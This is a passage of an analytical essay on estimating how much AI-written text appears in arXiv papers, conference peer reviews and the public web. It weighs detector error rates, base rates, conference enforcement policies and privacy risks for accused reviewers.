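One reason is that the two methods count different units. The mixture method was designed to estimate a share of sentences, although Elazar and Antoniak read the result as a share of papers. Pangram gives one label to a whole abstract. If two of an abstract's eight sentences are AI-written, the mixture method counts a quarter of the abstract, while Pangram counts all of it or none, depending on the label. If many authors in 2023 used a model for a sentence or two, Pangram would have missed much of what the mixture method picked up.

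The mixture method's sensitivity of 100% is also only an assumption. If it were actually 75%, the corrected shares for 2025 would be 40% and 25%, close to Pangram's, but those for 2023 would rise to 18% and 8%, further from Pangram's. The method may well have detected less AI text in 2025 than in 2023, since models had changed and some authors had learned to delete the best-known marker words. The published data are not enough to settle any of this.

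Chance also plays a part. Pangram's sample of 100 papers a month included only about 95 reviews from 2025, so its 43.3% estimate could easily be ten points too high or too low. Even so, the 20-point gap is nearly four times its standard error.

Abstracts may also exaggerate AI use, since an author can write a paper and use a model only for the abstract. Elazar and Antoniak therefore ran Pangram on the full text of 430 papers whose abstracts it had flagged, and it flagged 57.9% of them again. That lowers the 2025 shares to 26% of reviews and 16% of other papers. These figures leave out papers with a human-written abstract and an AI-written body, because the test covered only papers with flagged abstracts. Pangram flagged the full text of 51% of the reviews and 59% of the other papers tested. Elazar and Antoniak infer that review authors more often use AI for the abstract alone, but with 65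 reviews the difference could easily be chance.

The ratio of AI text in reviews to AI text in other papers varies less between estimates than the levels themselves do. In 2025, AI text was 1.5 times as common in reviews as in other papers by the mixture method, 1.9 times by Pangram on abstracts and 1.6 times by Pangram on full texts. So arXiv seems to be right that AI text is more common in reviews.

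### A higher rate of a small number

Restricting reviews would not necessarily remove much AI text. Elazar and Antoniak estimate that computer science gained about 12,000 reviews and 142,000 other papers in 2025. Scaling up Pangram's results, they estimate that 4,783 of the reviews were AI-generated, compared with 26,801 of the other papers, which is 5.6 times as many.

Those counts imply rates of 39.4% and 18.9%, but the paper elsewhere reports 43.3% and 23.3%. The total number of papers that Pangram flagged fits the higher rates better, and those rates give a ratio of 6.3. The mixture estimates give 7.8. The conclusion holds in each case because there are nearly twelve times as many other papers as reviews, and no plausible difference in rates would offset that.

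We can judge the rule as a detector that labels every review paper as AI-generated. By the paper's counts, it catches 15% of the AI-generated papers, and about 60% of the papers it flags are human-written.

The rule also burdens some fields much more than others. In a second sample, covering the ten most common subfields of computer science, reviews and position papers made up 49.2% of papers in Computers and Society, 23.4% in Software Engineering and 2.4% in Computer Vision. By topic, they made up 59.7% of papers on safety research and 33.8% on education, but 2.6% on computational mechanics. Computers and Society also had the highest estimated share of AI-generated papers of the ten subfields, at 20.2%, though most of its papers showed no sign of AI.

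The 49.2% figure is better read as the proportion of Computers and Society papers at risk of needing proof of peer review than as the proportion that "would be censored", as Elazar and Antoniak put it. The rule delays a review until a journal or conference has accepted it, and some of the reviews in the sample had presumably passed peer review already. The Decoder also reports arXiv's assurance that regular research on the social impacts of technology is unaffected. But research and reviews are hard to tell apart in that subfield, where one paper may argue a position, survey the literature and analyse data. Elazar and Antoniak admit that their program sorts papers by a typical computer scientist's idea of a review, and arXiv's moderators may well do the same.

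Estimates for groups of authors need even more care. Pangram flagged 11% of abstracts by authors with few well-cited papers and 7% of those by the most cited authors. But when Elazar and Antoniak checked 20 author records by hand, they found errors in 9, most of which merged a junior researcher with a senior one of the same name. They put the comparison in an appendix with a strong warning, which seems right for a result that could cast suspicion on every junior author.

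### What moderators have to read

arXiv's case does not depend entirely on the share of AI text. Its moderators are volunteers. Its list of content types, *Policies for specific content types*, does not name review articles or position papers among those it typically accepts, and it puts opinion pieces among those it typically rejects. Moderators had let good reviews in at their discretion, and discretion takes time when hundreds arrive each month. Asking for proof of peer review hands the judgment to people who have already read the paper.

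The number of AI-assisted papers is also a poor measure of moderators' workload. arXiv allows authors to use AI if they disclose it, and a sound experiment with a polished abstract takes a moderator no extra time. The workload depends on how many worthless papers each group contains and how long it takes to recognise them. Elazar and Antoniak could not measure this because they had only papers that arXiv had posted. They asked for data on submissions but did not get it. If moderators were already rejecting many more reviews than research papers, reviews took up more of their time than one would estimate from the posted papers.

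Even so, the rule could bring only modest relief. By Elazar and Antoniak's figures, the number of computer science papers grew by about 50,000 between 2024 and 2025, four times the number of reviews posted in 2025. They also doubt that reviews will remain the easiest kind of paper to generate as AI systems get better at producing ordinary research.

arXiv has since widened its rules. As Gault (2026) recounts, it began in January 2026 to require that an established author endorse each new one, and in May it announced one-year bans for people who submit careless AI-generated papers. On 1 October it limited every submitter, in every field, to two papers a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls this limit a stopgap and gives the figures that the earlier announcement lacked: 40,363 submissions in September 2026, against 20,569 two years before, and almost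 9,000 support tickets. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told the press that a fairly small proportion of authors send in many low-quality papers and take up too much of the moderators' time. Lin and colleagues had seen a hint of this in 2025, when they found a growing number of authors who posted more than three surveys in a month with hardly any collaborators.

A limit on volume fits that complaint better than a limit on reviews. It also spares arXiv from deciding who or what wrote a paper, though it will delay some honest and productive researchers. It is too early to tell whether the limit works. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October, the first month under the limit. Submissions per day rose about 1% from September, which is one day shorter.

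## ICLR 2026: from a share of AI reviews to accusations against reviewers

In November 2025 ICLR made the reviews for its 2026 conference public, and authors soon started sharing the strange ones. One reviewer objected to "too much empty space" in a paper, probably because a language model had failed to read the figures. Another pasted in a model's answer, including its opening remarks. *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* collects several such cases. The researcher Graham Neubig offered a bounty for an analysis of the conference's submissions, and the detection company Pangram accepted the offer.

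Pangram scanned 75,800 reviews and 19,490 papers, by the count in Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). Writing for the company on 18 November, Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, reported that its program had labelled 15,899 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated. It found some AI involvement in more than half. The papers contained less AI text: 61% were mostly human-written, and 9% had more than 50% AI content. (For the same conference two years earlier, the mixture method had estimated 10.6% of review sentences.)

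As a control, Pangram ran the same program on reviews from ICLR 2022. It labelled about one in 1,000 as lightly edited with AI, one in 5,000 as moderately edited, one in 10,000 as heavily edited, and none as fully AI-generated. Those rates imply that the control had roughly 10,000 reviews or more. With zero errors in 10,000 reviews, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000. So if people still write as they did in 2022, mistakes on purely human text explain at most about 20 of the 15,899 reviews labelled fully AI-generated. But the control contains no human-written reviews polished with ChatGPT, and ICLR's rules allowed reviewers to use AI for spelling and grammar.

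Pangram sells detection, and Emi's post ends by calling on conferences and publishers to adopt it. That is a reason to look for tests by others, and some exist. Emi also writes that the company did not mean to call out individual offenders, but it published its results, including labels for individual reviews, on a public website.

### What the organisers did

ICLR had already required authors and reviewers to disclose any use of a language model. On 19 November it announced that it would use detectors only to decide which papers and reviews to examine first. Area chairs, the senior researchers who each oversee reviews for a batch of papers, would make the decisions. They would reject a paper only if they found concrete evidence, such as invented references. Reviewers who had posted false claims could have their own papers rejected. The organisers asked authors to send them evidence of such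 reviews in confidence.

ICLR reports in its later retrospective that it ran two detectors on all the reviews and told area chairs only about those that both had labelled entirely AI-generated. Area chairs treated the label as one sign of a poor review, alongside others such as extreme brevity. Reviewers whom area chairs repeatedly flagged for low quality lose their place in the reviewer pool, but the retrospective does not give their number. The organisers also rejected every paper with a confirmed invented reference, after at least three people had checked it, and let the authors appeal.

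Requiring two detectors to agree may help less than it seems, because detectors that look for the same style are likely to make mistakes on the same reviews. If each wrongly flagged 0.1% of human reviews and their mistakes were independent, both would flag only one human review in a million.

### From 21% to one reviewer

Pangram did not label 59,901 of the reviews fully AI-generated. If people wrote all of them, a detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag about 60 reviews in a group of that size, and one with a rate of 1% would wrongly flag about 599. Removing 599 reviews, or 0.8% of the total, would lower the share only from 21% to about 20%. But the errors matter a great deal to the people who wrote those reviews, and knowing the share doesn't help identify them among thousands of correct flags.

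Mixture models can be used to accuse individuals too. Once someone has estimated the share α, dividing the AI part of the mixture by the whole gives the probability that a text with the words *x* came from AI:

α*Q*(*x*) / ((1 − α)*P*(*x*) + α*Q*(*x*)).

The 55% in the earlier one-word example came from this calculation: 0.011 / (0.009 + 0.011). Liang's group published only shares, and Saad and Ting used probabilities for single papers in their calculation but did not publish them. Those were choices about how to use the method, and another analyst could choose differently.

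The restraint is justified because the probability that a review is AI-written depends partly on how many other reviewers used AI. If an AI is 100 times as likely as a human to produce the words in a review, that same review has a 50% chance of being AI-written when 1% of all reviews are, and a 96% chance when 21% are.

Errors that barely affect the estimated share of AI text can also make the probability for a single sentence badly wrong. In the earlier example of two adjectives that always appear together, counting them as separate evidence lowered the estimated share only from 10% to 9.6%. But it raises the probability that a sentence containing both words is AI-written from the correct 55% to 93%.

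### How good the best detectors have become

Commercial detectors are much better at judging single texts than this simple word model. They are also much better than the detectors of 2023, which Liang's group found were biased against non-native English speakers. Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work* describes false accusations against students around that time. It also reports that OpenAI held back a detection tool, partly out of concern for people who write English as a second language.

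*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested four detectors on 1,992 human passages from six genres and on matching passages by four language models. Jabarian and Imas declare no conflicts of interest. Pangram's false positive rate was zero for novels, blogs and résumés and at most 0.75% for any genre. The highest rate for any genre was 2.4% for GPTZero and 78% for an older open program. Jabarian and Imas suggest that institutions first set a cap on false positives, then compare how much AI text each detector still catches. With a cap of 0.5%, only Pangram still caught AI text reliably. These results may make the detectors look somewhat better than they are, because the researchers chose each detector's thresholds using the same passages they tested it on.

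The research group Epoch AI tested the versions of Pangram and GPTZero available in June 2026 on 495 human passages, and neither detector flagged any. Both missed about a tenth of the AI passages that imitated a particular author's style, and about a quarter of those in scientific writing. With no errors in 495 human passages, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.6%, which would mean about 360 false flags among 59,901 human reviews. Tests of this size can show that a detector is good, but not that it is good enough to be the only evidence for punishing someone.

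The 2023 finding therefore no longer holds for the best detectors, at least when people write without help. But neither of the newer tests assessed non-native writers separately, and the kind of help they often want creates a different problem.

### Polishing and writing

Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, started from 3,499 reviews written in 2017 or earlier. They had language models polish them, expand their main points into new reviews, or write reviews of the same papers from scratch. On the harder part of their test, which used newer models and more varied prompts, the two best detectors gave these results:

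| Kind of review | Labelled "AI" by Pangram | Labelled "AI" by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Human, polished by a model | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| Expanded by a model from human points | 92.6% | 89.4% |
| Written by a model, basic prompt | 97.0% | 96.0% |

Pangram's error rate on polished reviews ranged from 0.5% when GPT-5 did the polishing to 5.5% with one of the open models. The prompt made a bigger difference. When the researchers attached the paper, or did not tell the model to preserve the content, the model sometimes added new points. Pangram labelled around 20% of reviews polished this way as AI.

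Suppose reviewers wrote 20,000 of the ICLR reviews themselves and had a model polish them. Pangram would label about 620 of these "AI" if the reviewers gave the model careful instructions, and about 4,000 if the instructions were careless. The larger figure is a quarter of all the "AI" labels Pangram gave out. Nearly all reviews by people who read the paper, noted their objections and had a model write them up would also get the label. Saha and colleagues are probably right that 21% overstates the share of reviews written with no human input, but nobody can say by how much, because nobody knows how ICLR's reviewers used their models.

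They also compared each review with 45 AI-written reviews of the same paper. Average similarity was highest for fully generated reviews, lower for polished ones and lowest for human ones, which would be useful for comparing large groups. But the ranges overlapped so much that a classifier using these similarities wrongly flagged 4% to 8% of polished reviews and 2% to 4% of human ones.

Saha and colleagues conclude that conferences cannot currently enforce a rule that allows polishing but forbids AI writing. This seems right if a label alone leads to punishment, but it is less clear for a procedure like ICLR's, where the label only prompts an area chair to look at the review. A total ban is easier to enforce fairly, though it would miss most small violations such as polishing, since Pangram labelled 74.7% of the polished reviews as human. Reviewers can also deliberately evade detection to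 some extent, because running fully generated reviews through a paraphrasing tool reduced the share Pangram labelled as AI from 100% to 44.6%.

Error rates were also noticeable for reviews that a model had translated. People who write in a second language have more reason to use a model to translate or polish their text, so they may again face more false accusations than native speakers, even if detectors judge their unaided writing fairly.

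### Two conferences that rejected papers

In March 2026, ICML enforced a total ban against reviewers who had agreed to it. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains that the organisers hid a randomly chosen marking in each paper rather than using a general AI-text detector. When a reviewer gave the paper to a model and copied its answer, the marking often left a recognisable trace. A person then checked every case. The organisers calculated a probability of 0.0001 that they had wrongly flagged even one review covered by the ban. Because they chose the markings at random, this calculation depends much less on assumptions about how people write.

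The ICML organisers caught 795 reviews, by 506 reviewers, that broke the ban on language models. They rejected 497 papers because a reviewer connected with the submission had broken the ban. The organisers admit that their method catches mostly careless people. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports an anonymous survey with 1,486 responses, in which 22.5% of respondents under the ban said they had used a language model anyway. The 506 reviewers caught were about 3% of all ICML reviewers, though not all reviewers were under the ban. People who answer a survey may differ from those who don't, but the survey gave the conference an estimate of how common violations were without exposing anyone.

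A few months later NeurIPS (2026) acted on position papers, for which its rule allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar small changes. The organisers had Pangram check passages of about 100 words, and scored each paper by the percentage flagged. They rejected 178 of 969 submissions with no ordinary right of appeal. For another 123, they asked authors for evidence, such as version histories, that they had developed the content themselves.

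The organisers had reasonable grounds for trusting high scores. Pangram flagged none of 159 papers from a similar conference in 2022, and none of the permitted uses of AI in the organisers' own experiment. But that experiment used only ten passages, and finding no errors in ten is compatible with an error rate of up to 26%. Saha and colleagues note that if errors were independent, Pangram would be very unlikely to flag half the passages in a merely polished paper. They add that one author's style could cause errors throughout a paper, and their short reviews provide no evidence about this.

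Some of the rejections also relied on evidence from outside the paper. Authors could normally appeal at a score of 80% to 90%, but not if any co-author had another rejected submission, or if an author had submitted several papers alone and at least one had a high score. Such patterns may well be more common among people who generate papers carelessly, but they are weak evidence that a particular author did so.

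### Matching the evidence to the rule

Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia (2026), in *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection*, argue that conferences are using detectors to answer the wrong question. Most conferences allow a reviewer to write a full assessment and have a model fix the English. They forbid pasting a confidential paper into a public chatbot, even if the reviewer then writes every word of the review themselves. A detector would be more likely to flag the reviewer who followed the rules.

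They propose comparing the hypothesis that a review was written in a way the rule permits with the hypothesis that it was written in a way the rule forbids. The evidence could include the text, disclosures, edit histories and records from approved AI tools. The conference would decide in advance how many rule-abiding people it is willing to flag, and anyone accused could see and contest the evidence. The result might be a 38% probability of forbidden drafting, with a warning that the estimate is unreliable for short reviews.

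The base-rate problem remains when detectors are used to find rule-breaking. In one example with 20,000 submissions, 1% of which broke the rule, a good detector catches 160 of the 200 violators but also flags 198 innocent authors.

The proposal would be hard to carry out. Nobody has a large collection of reviews with reliable records of how people produced them, and gathering edit histories would intrude on reviewers' privacy, as Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia acknowledge. But setting an acceptable error rate beforehand requires no new technology. NeurIPS chose its shorter passages only after a first scan of the submissions.

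### Authors who receive careless reviews

Caution about accusing reviewers can hurt authors. *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* describes a promising paper that was withdrawn after two very negative reviews, both of which Pangram had labelled 100% AI-generated. Knowing the conference's overall share of AI-generated reviews doesn't help those authors. They need someone to examine the two reviews in time to affect the decision, and a detector can give an area chair a reason to do so.

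Often the remedy doesn't depend on who wrote the review. If a reviewer complains that a paper lacks information it plainly contains, an area chair can disregard the complaint without establishing whether a model produced it. AI use isn't necessarily what makes a review bad, either. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found that AI reviews were better than those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. (They were testing AI as a reviewer, which is different from a hurried person pasting in whatever comes out.)

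Relying on complaints works less well when the careless review is favourable. Plagiarism Today asks why an author would report one, and Emi found that review scores rose with the amount of AI involvement. An undeserved high score harms other authors competing for acceptance, who have no way of knowing about it. Screening all reviews and having a person read the flagged ones may be the only practical remedy. ICML randomly assigned reviewers to the ban or to the permissive rule, and the assignment made almost no difference to scores or decisions. That gives some reassurance about limited AI help, but many reviewers in both groups broke their rule, so the comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of AI use itself.

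### Publishing a share without exposing people

A conference that wants to publish only the share of reviews written with AI can delete the scores of single reviews after calculating it. Deleting them matters because reviewers' identities can leak. During ICLR's discussion period, someone exploited a flaw in OpenReview to collect and release the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs for many submissions, and reports of threats and harassment followed. ICLR doesn't link these to AI labels, but anyone with the leaked names could have matched them to the labels on Pangram's website. Outsiders can still scan public reviews again after a conference deletes its scores, but the conference avoids creating an official list of suspects.

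Groups in a published breakdown need a minimum size, much like the privacy thresholds that AI providers apply to their logs. The minimum also has to hold for groups whose figures readers can work out by subtraction. If a conference reports 100 AI-written reviews out of 500, and 97 out of the 497 from outside one country, readers can infer that all three reviews from that country were AI-written. A larger group may not be protected either, since a figure of 38 out of 40 puts everyone in the group under suspicion.

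Intervals make it harder to read too much into a small group's figure. If a detector flags 6 of 30 reviews from one country, the flagged share is 20%, but chance alone gives a 95% interval of about 8% to 39%. This interval doesn't account for differences in how people use AI. If 20 of the 30 reviewers had written their own reviews and asked a model for careless polishing, they would be expected to receive four of the six flags, based on Saha and colleagues' rate of around 20%.

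Large samples do not remove the risk for individuals. Suppose a conference correctly reports that 85% of reviews from one country are AI-written, and a reader then receives a review from that country whose wording a human and an AI are equally likely to produce. Because *P*(*x*) equals *Q*(*x*), the formula for a single text gives an 85% probability that the review is AI-written, based entirely on the reviewer's country. A conference can use such a figure internally to decide where reviewers need language help or clearer rules, without publishing it by country.

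## The public web, 2019–2026: combining imperfect detectors

Unlike the reviews submitted to a conference, web pages have no complete list, so an estimate for the whole web needs a carefully designed sample. Visokay and colleagues combine such a sample with separate detector error rates for different kinds of page. They estimate that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or edited.

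### Sampling by place in the link network

The pages come from Common Crawl, a public archive of regular web scans. The sample has 5,118,347 pages from 505,974 domains (registered site addresses) in 71 scans, from January 2019 to August 2026. It includes only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, or about 80 English words, which excludes 42% of the pages the archive captured. The archive doesn't include anything behind a login, so it lacks much of social media.

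A simple random sample would contain too few of the best-known sites to draw many conclusions about them. Visokay and colleagues therefore divided domains into six tiers by PageRank, which measures how central a domain is in the web's link network. A domain's PageRank can be read as the share of time a surfer following links at random would spend there. The most central tier has only about 900 domains, such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive. The least central has 90% of all domains, mostly small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. From each scan they took every domain in the top tier and a random selection from the other tiers, then picked pages at random within each domain.

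This makes central sites far too common in the sample. Among English-only pages from before 2022, the most central tier supplied 19% of the sample but holds about 4% of all eligible pages, while the least central tier supplied 13% but holds about 38%. Poststratification corrects for this by estimating a share for each kind of page and then averaging the shares, weighted by how many pages of that kind the web contains.

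For example, suppose 5% of pages are central and 10% of those are AI-assisted, while 30% of the remaining pages are. The true share is 29%. A sample with equal numbers of both kinds would give 20%, but weighting the two results by 5% and 95% gives the correct 29%. The researchers apply this weighting across nearly 400 combinations of tier, language, length and domain ending (such as .com or .gov).

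### Two noisy readings of each page

Visokay and colleagues ran two free detectors. Open Pangram, a public version of the commercial program, learned from labelled examples and scored every page. Binoculars measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models. It scored only pages with some English.

As in the astronomy model, whether a page is AI-assisted is a hidden yes or no. Each detector's verdict is a noisy reading of it. Let *p* be the share among pages of one kind, and let detectors A and B have sensitivities *S*_A and *S*_B and false positive rates *F*_A and *F*_B. The probability that A flags a page and B does not is

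*p* × *S*_A × (1 − *S*_B) + (1 − *p*) × *F*_A × (1 − *F*_B).

Similar formulas cover the other three outcomes. Where only one detector ran, the formula is the one used to derive the Rogan–Gladen correction. The calculation finds shares and error rates that together make all the verdicts probable, and it requires outside information about the error rates.

The false positive rates come from a baseline of 30 scans made before 2022, and they vary by language, length, tier and domain ending. Open Pangram wrongly flagged 5.2% of English-only .com pages and 2.2% of .edu pages, while Binoculars wrongly flagged 3.0% and 4.9%. Using a single rate for all pages would therefore overstate AI use on .com pages relative to .edu pages with Open Pangram, and understate it with Binoculars.

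Sensitivity has to be estimated from benchmarks of known AI text, separately for English and for all other languages together. The researchers excluded benchmark texts that came from the collection on which open Pangram was trained. Including them would have raised its measured sensitivity on fully AI-generated English text from 72.5% to 89.9% and lowered the estimated share by about a fifth. Sensitivity varies widely across the remaining benchmarks, from 66% to 100% for open Pangram in English. The model includes this variation as uncertainty instead of using only an average.

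The model is Bayesian, so it starts with a range of plausible values for every unknown and uses the data to narrow them. It produces 8,000 sets of values, each with its own error rates and shares of AI text. A set with a higher false positive rate usually has a lower share. The reported interval for August 2026, 22.9% to 24.4%, contains the middle 95% of the 8,000 shares, so it reflects uncertainty about the error rates as well as chance in the sample.

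### Why the commercial detector did not get a vote

Multiplying the two detectors' rates is valid only if their mistakes are independent. Their false positives are independent. Of 1.77 million English and bilingual pages from before 2022, 5,278 were flagged by both detectors, close to the 5,422 expected if they were independent.

Pangram 4, the commercial version, would have violated this assumption. On one benchmark it missed 36% of the AI texts that open Pangram missed, but only 4% of those that open Pangram caught. Counting its results as independent evidence would have made the interval too narrow.

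The researchers used Pangram 4 as a check instead. Open Pangram flagged 1,593 of 20,100 pages from before 2022. Pangram 4 flagged only two, neither of which open Pangram had flagged, so open Pangram's flags in those years were almost certainly errors.

The misses of open Pangram and Binoculars also overlap, though less strongly. Visokay and colleagues expect this to make their estimate slightly too low.

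### A quarter of pages, unevenly spread

Those 1,593 flags are a raw flagged share of 7.9%, at a time when the true share was close to zero. The corrected share for December 2021 is about 1.9%, though part of the drop comes from reweighting. Even that is probably nearly all error, since Pangram 4 flagged almost nothing. If the 2026 figure contains the same leftover error, the simple formula would lower it from 23.6% to about 22%.

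The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. By August 2026 it varied greatly between kinds of page:

| Kind of page | Estimated share, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Most central tier | 11.6% |
| Least central tier | 27.5% |
| English only | 32.8% |
| English and another language | 20.2% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com | 29.5% |
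| .org | 14.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |

Central and peripheral sites differ in language, length and domain ending, but giving every tier the same mix of these barely changes the gap between them. The two least central tiers account for 79% of the growth since December 2021, largely because they hold 70% of the pages. With the mix of tiers held constant, the share rose by 24 percentage points in those two tiers and by 16 elsewhere.

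The difference between long pages (30.2%) and short ones (15.2%) is less certain. The model assumes that detectors catch AI text equally well at every length, but they usually do worse on short texts.

A random surfer, who moves between pages by following links, would also see a smaller share of AI text than 24%, because they would spend about 30% of their time in the top tier. Weighting the tiers by that time instead of by pages gives a share of roughly 16% to 21%.

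### Existing pages and new pages

The 24% describes the stock of pages, including many that people wrote long before ChatGPT. Other studies measure the flow of pages that appeared in a certain period, which can give a very different figure.

In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study by Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), Open Pangram flagged 10% of the English pages in the July 2026 scan, but 35% of those with a publication date after ChatGPT's release. Only 10% to 15% of pages have a date, so the 35% may not hold for undated pages such as shop listings.

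Pew's 10% is much lower than the 32.8% for English-only pages, even though both studies used the same detector and the same archive. Pew did not correct for errors, but doing so would raise its estimate to only about 13%, assuming a sensitivity of 72% and the 1% false positive rate Pew found before ChatGPT. The definition of a page explains more of the difference. Visokay and colleagues calculate that their detector would flag 13% to 19% of all English captures if they included those with little or no main text. They write that this range "brackets" Pew's 10%, but 10% lies below it. The studies' different cut-offs for flagging a page may explain the rest, since Pew's set-up also flagged fewer pages before ChatGPT.

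Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, estimated how much new web text is written with AI by examining the earliest copy of each page in the Internet Archive. By mid-2025, the commercial detector Pangram labelled about 35% of newly archived English websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted. Some of these pages were probably older than their first archived copy, so the figure is probably too low for new pages.

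The highest figure comes from *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* by Graphite, a marketing agency. Graphite took 55,400 English articles from Common Crawl and averaged the results of three commercial detectors. This method classed 49.9% of articles from the first quarter of 2026 as primarily AI-generated. If the error rates Graphite measured are right, correcting for them lowers this only to 49.6%.

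Pangram flagged 1.8% of the articles in Graphite's control, which were dated before ChatGPT, but Pangram 4 flagged almost none of the pages that Common Crawl captured before 2022. The two tests used different detector versions and kinds of page, but some site owners may also have rewritten old articles or put false dates on new ones. Capture dates are a safer control because site owners cannot change them.

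*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) ran Pangram on 186,507 newspaper articles published online in the summer of 2025 and found AI use in 9.1%, with 5.2% labelled AI-generated and 3.9% mixed. The share was 1.7% at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. Some members of the team work for Pangram, but in independent tests its false positive rate on news is too low to explain much of the 9.1%. Even with old pages included, the average web page contains more AI text than new newspaper articles do, probably because most web pages have no editor and many exist mainly to sell something.

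*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) counts whole sites rather than single pages. It scores 15 pages from each site with Binoculars and classifies the site from the spread of scores, which reduces the effect of errors on individual pages. Of the sites that Common Crawl first archived in early 2026, 20.9% were mostly AI-written, up from 2.0% in late 2022. In 2025, 44% of 10,000 how-to queries on Bing returned at least one mostly AI-written site in the top ten results.

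| Study | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages with enough text, any language, August 2026 | 24% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release, July 2026 | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly archived English websites, mid-2025 | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | 50% |
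| Russell and colleagues | New US newspaper articles, summer 2025 | 9% |
| He and Govindan | Newly archived sites, early 2026 | 21% |

These studies also differ in how easily readers can identify whose articles were tested. Graphite left web addresses out of its published data so that nobody could identify the companies behind the articles. Russell and colleagues say they are not accusing anyone, but their paper links its examples to the original articles and to Pangram's results for them.

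### Can the stock speed up while the flow stands still?

Graphite finds that the AI share of new articles has stayed near half since early 2025, which Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) describes as stalled growth. The AI-assisted share of all existing pages can still rise. Suppose 10% of existing pages are AI-assisted, and each year new pages replace a fifth of the web, half of them AI-assisted. The AI-assisted share of all pages reaches 18% after one year and 24.4% after two.

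But the yearly gain in this example shrinks from 8 points to 6.4, whereas Visokay and colleagues find that growth nearly doubled. Pew's uncorrected figures for .com pages also accelerated, rising by 1.2 points between the first and second halves of 2025 and by 2.7 points in the following half-year, so the acceleration doesn't come only from Visokay and colleagues' model. However, Pew used the same detector.

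The most likely explanation is that Graphite covers only dated English articles, and other kinds of page adopted AI later. Sites that use AI also publish more. In He and Govindan's search results, older sites that had switched to AI text added pages at 2.3 times their earlier rate, while other sites slowed to 0.7 times theirs. The number of AI pages added each year can therefore grow even if the typical new article is no more likely to be AI-written.

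### What the interval leaves out

The interval of 22.9% to 24.4% depends on assumptions that the data cannot fully test.

As in the arXiv study, false positive rates measured on early texts may no longer hold for later ones. The model therefore lets each error rate shift once after 2021. Fourteen other versions with such a shift give estimates between 22.3% and 24.2%. A version with no shift gives 27.7%, but it fits the data much worse.

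When Visokay and colleagues let the false positive rate drift continually in a smaller trial, the estimated share of AI text in the latest scan fell to between 9% and 22%, depending on how much drift they allowed. They could not tell from the data whether this version or the one with a single shift was more accurate. Flags alone do not show whether an increase comes from more AI text or more mistakes.

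Pew's figures give some reason to doubt the lower end of that range. From early 2021 to early 2026, the flagged share rose only from 0.6% to 1.0% of .edu pages and from 0.4% to 0.8% of .gov pages. If open Pangram had begun to flag much more human writing, it should have done so on .edu and .gov pages too. It could still have begun to flag more human writing only in commercial templates.

The same figures give some reason to doubt the 6.1% and 5.8% that Visokay and colleagues report for .edu and .gov. Those estimates are at least six times as high as Pew's, while their .com estimate is only about three times as high. Their model uses one general time trend and lets each group depart from it only gradually, which may make the estimates for small groups too close to those for the rest of the web.

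Sensitivity is an even bigger problem, because much of the benchmark text comes from older models. Binoculars detected nearly all the sites that He and Govindan made with the Wix website builder in 2025, but none of the 67 they made after Wix changed its builder in September 2026. It also detected none of the test sites written by GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5.

Binoculars did badly in the web sample too. It caught 36% to 73% of AI-assisted English texts on benchmarks, but flagged only 8% to 13% of the pages that open Pangram flagged in recent scans. The appendix describes it as "close to uninformative". The headline figure is therefore mostly a corrected version of open Pangram's result, even though two detectors were used.

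The fitted sensitivity for that one detector is surprisingly high. The appendix reports sensitivity minus false positive rate, which reaches 0.97 for some English pages before 2022. Sensitivity must therefore have started at 97% or more, and the fitted shift lowers it to about 93%. Open Pangram caught only 72% of the AI texts in RAID, the largest English benchmark used. If it also caught only 72% of AI-written web pages, the simple formula would give an English-only share of about 43% instead of 33%.

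RAID may be harder than ordinary web text, and in another test, open Pangram detected 94% of texts that people had written with current models. Still, this uncertainty is far larger than the published interval of 32.2% to 33.4%, and it points towards more AI text. For pages without English, where only one detector ran, the estimate ranges from 13% to 18%, depending on the assumed shift.

Commercial detectors keep up better. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026), Pangram 4.1 flagged no human documents and caught 96.7% of fully AI-generated ones. But He and Govindan estimate that classifying 100,000 sites would cost over $100,000 with Pangram and about $300 with Binoculars. A cheaper option would be to run the commercial detector on a random sample of recent pages and use the results to recalibrate the free one. Visokay and colleagues did this only for pages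 from before 2022, where it could reveal human text wrongly flagged as AI but not missed AI text.

The interval is also too narrow because the model treats pages as independent after adjusting for tier, language, length and domain ending. Pages from the same site tend to be alike, since one owner usually decides whether to use AI, but modelling each of the half-million domains would have taken too much computation.

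## Posts on Medium, Quora, Reddit and LinkedIn: what is counted decides the number

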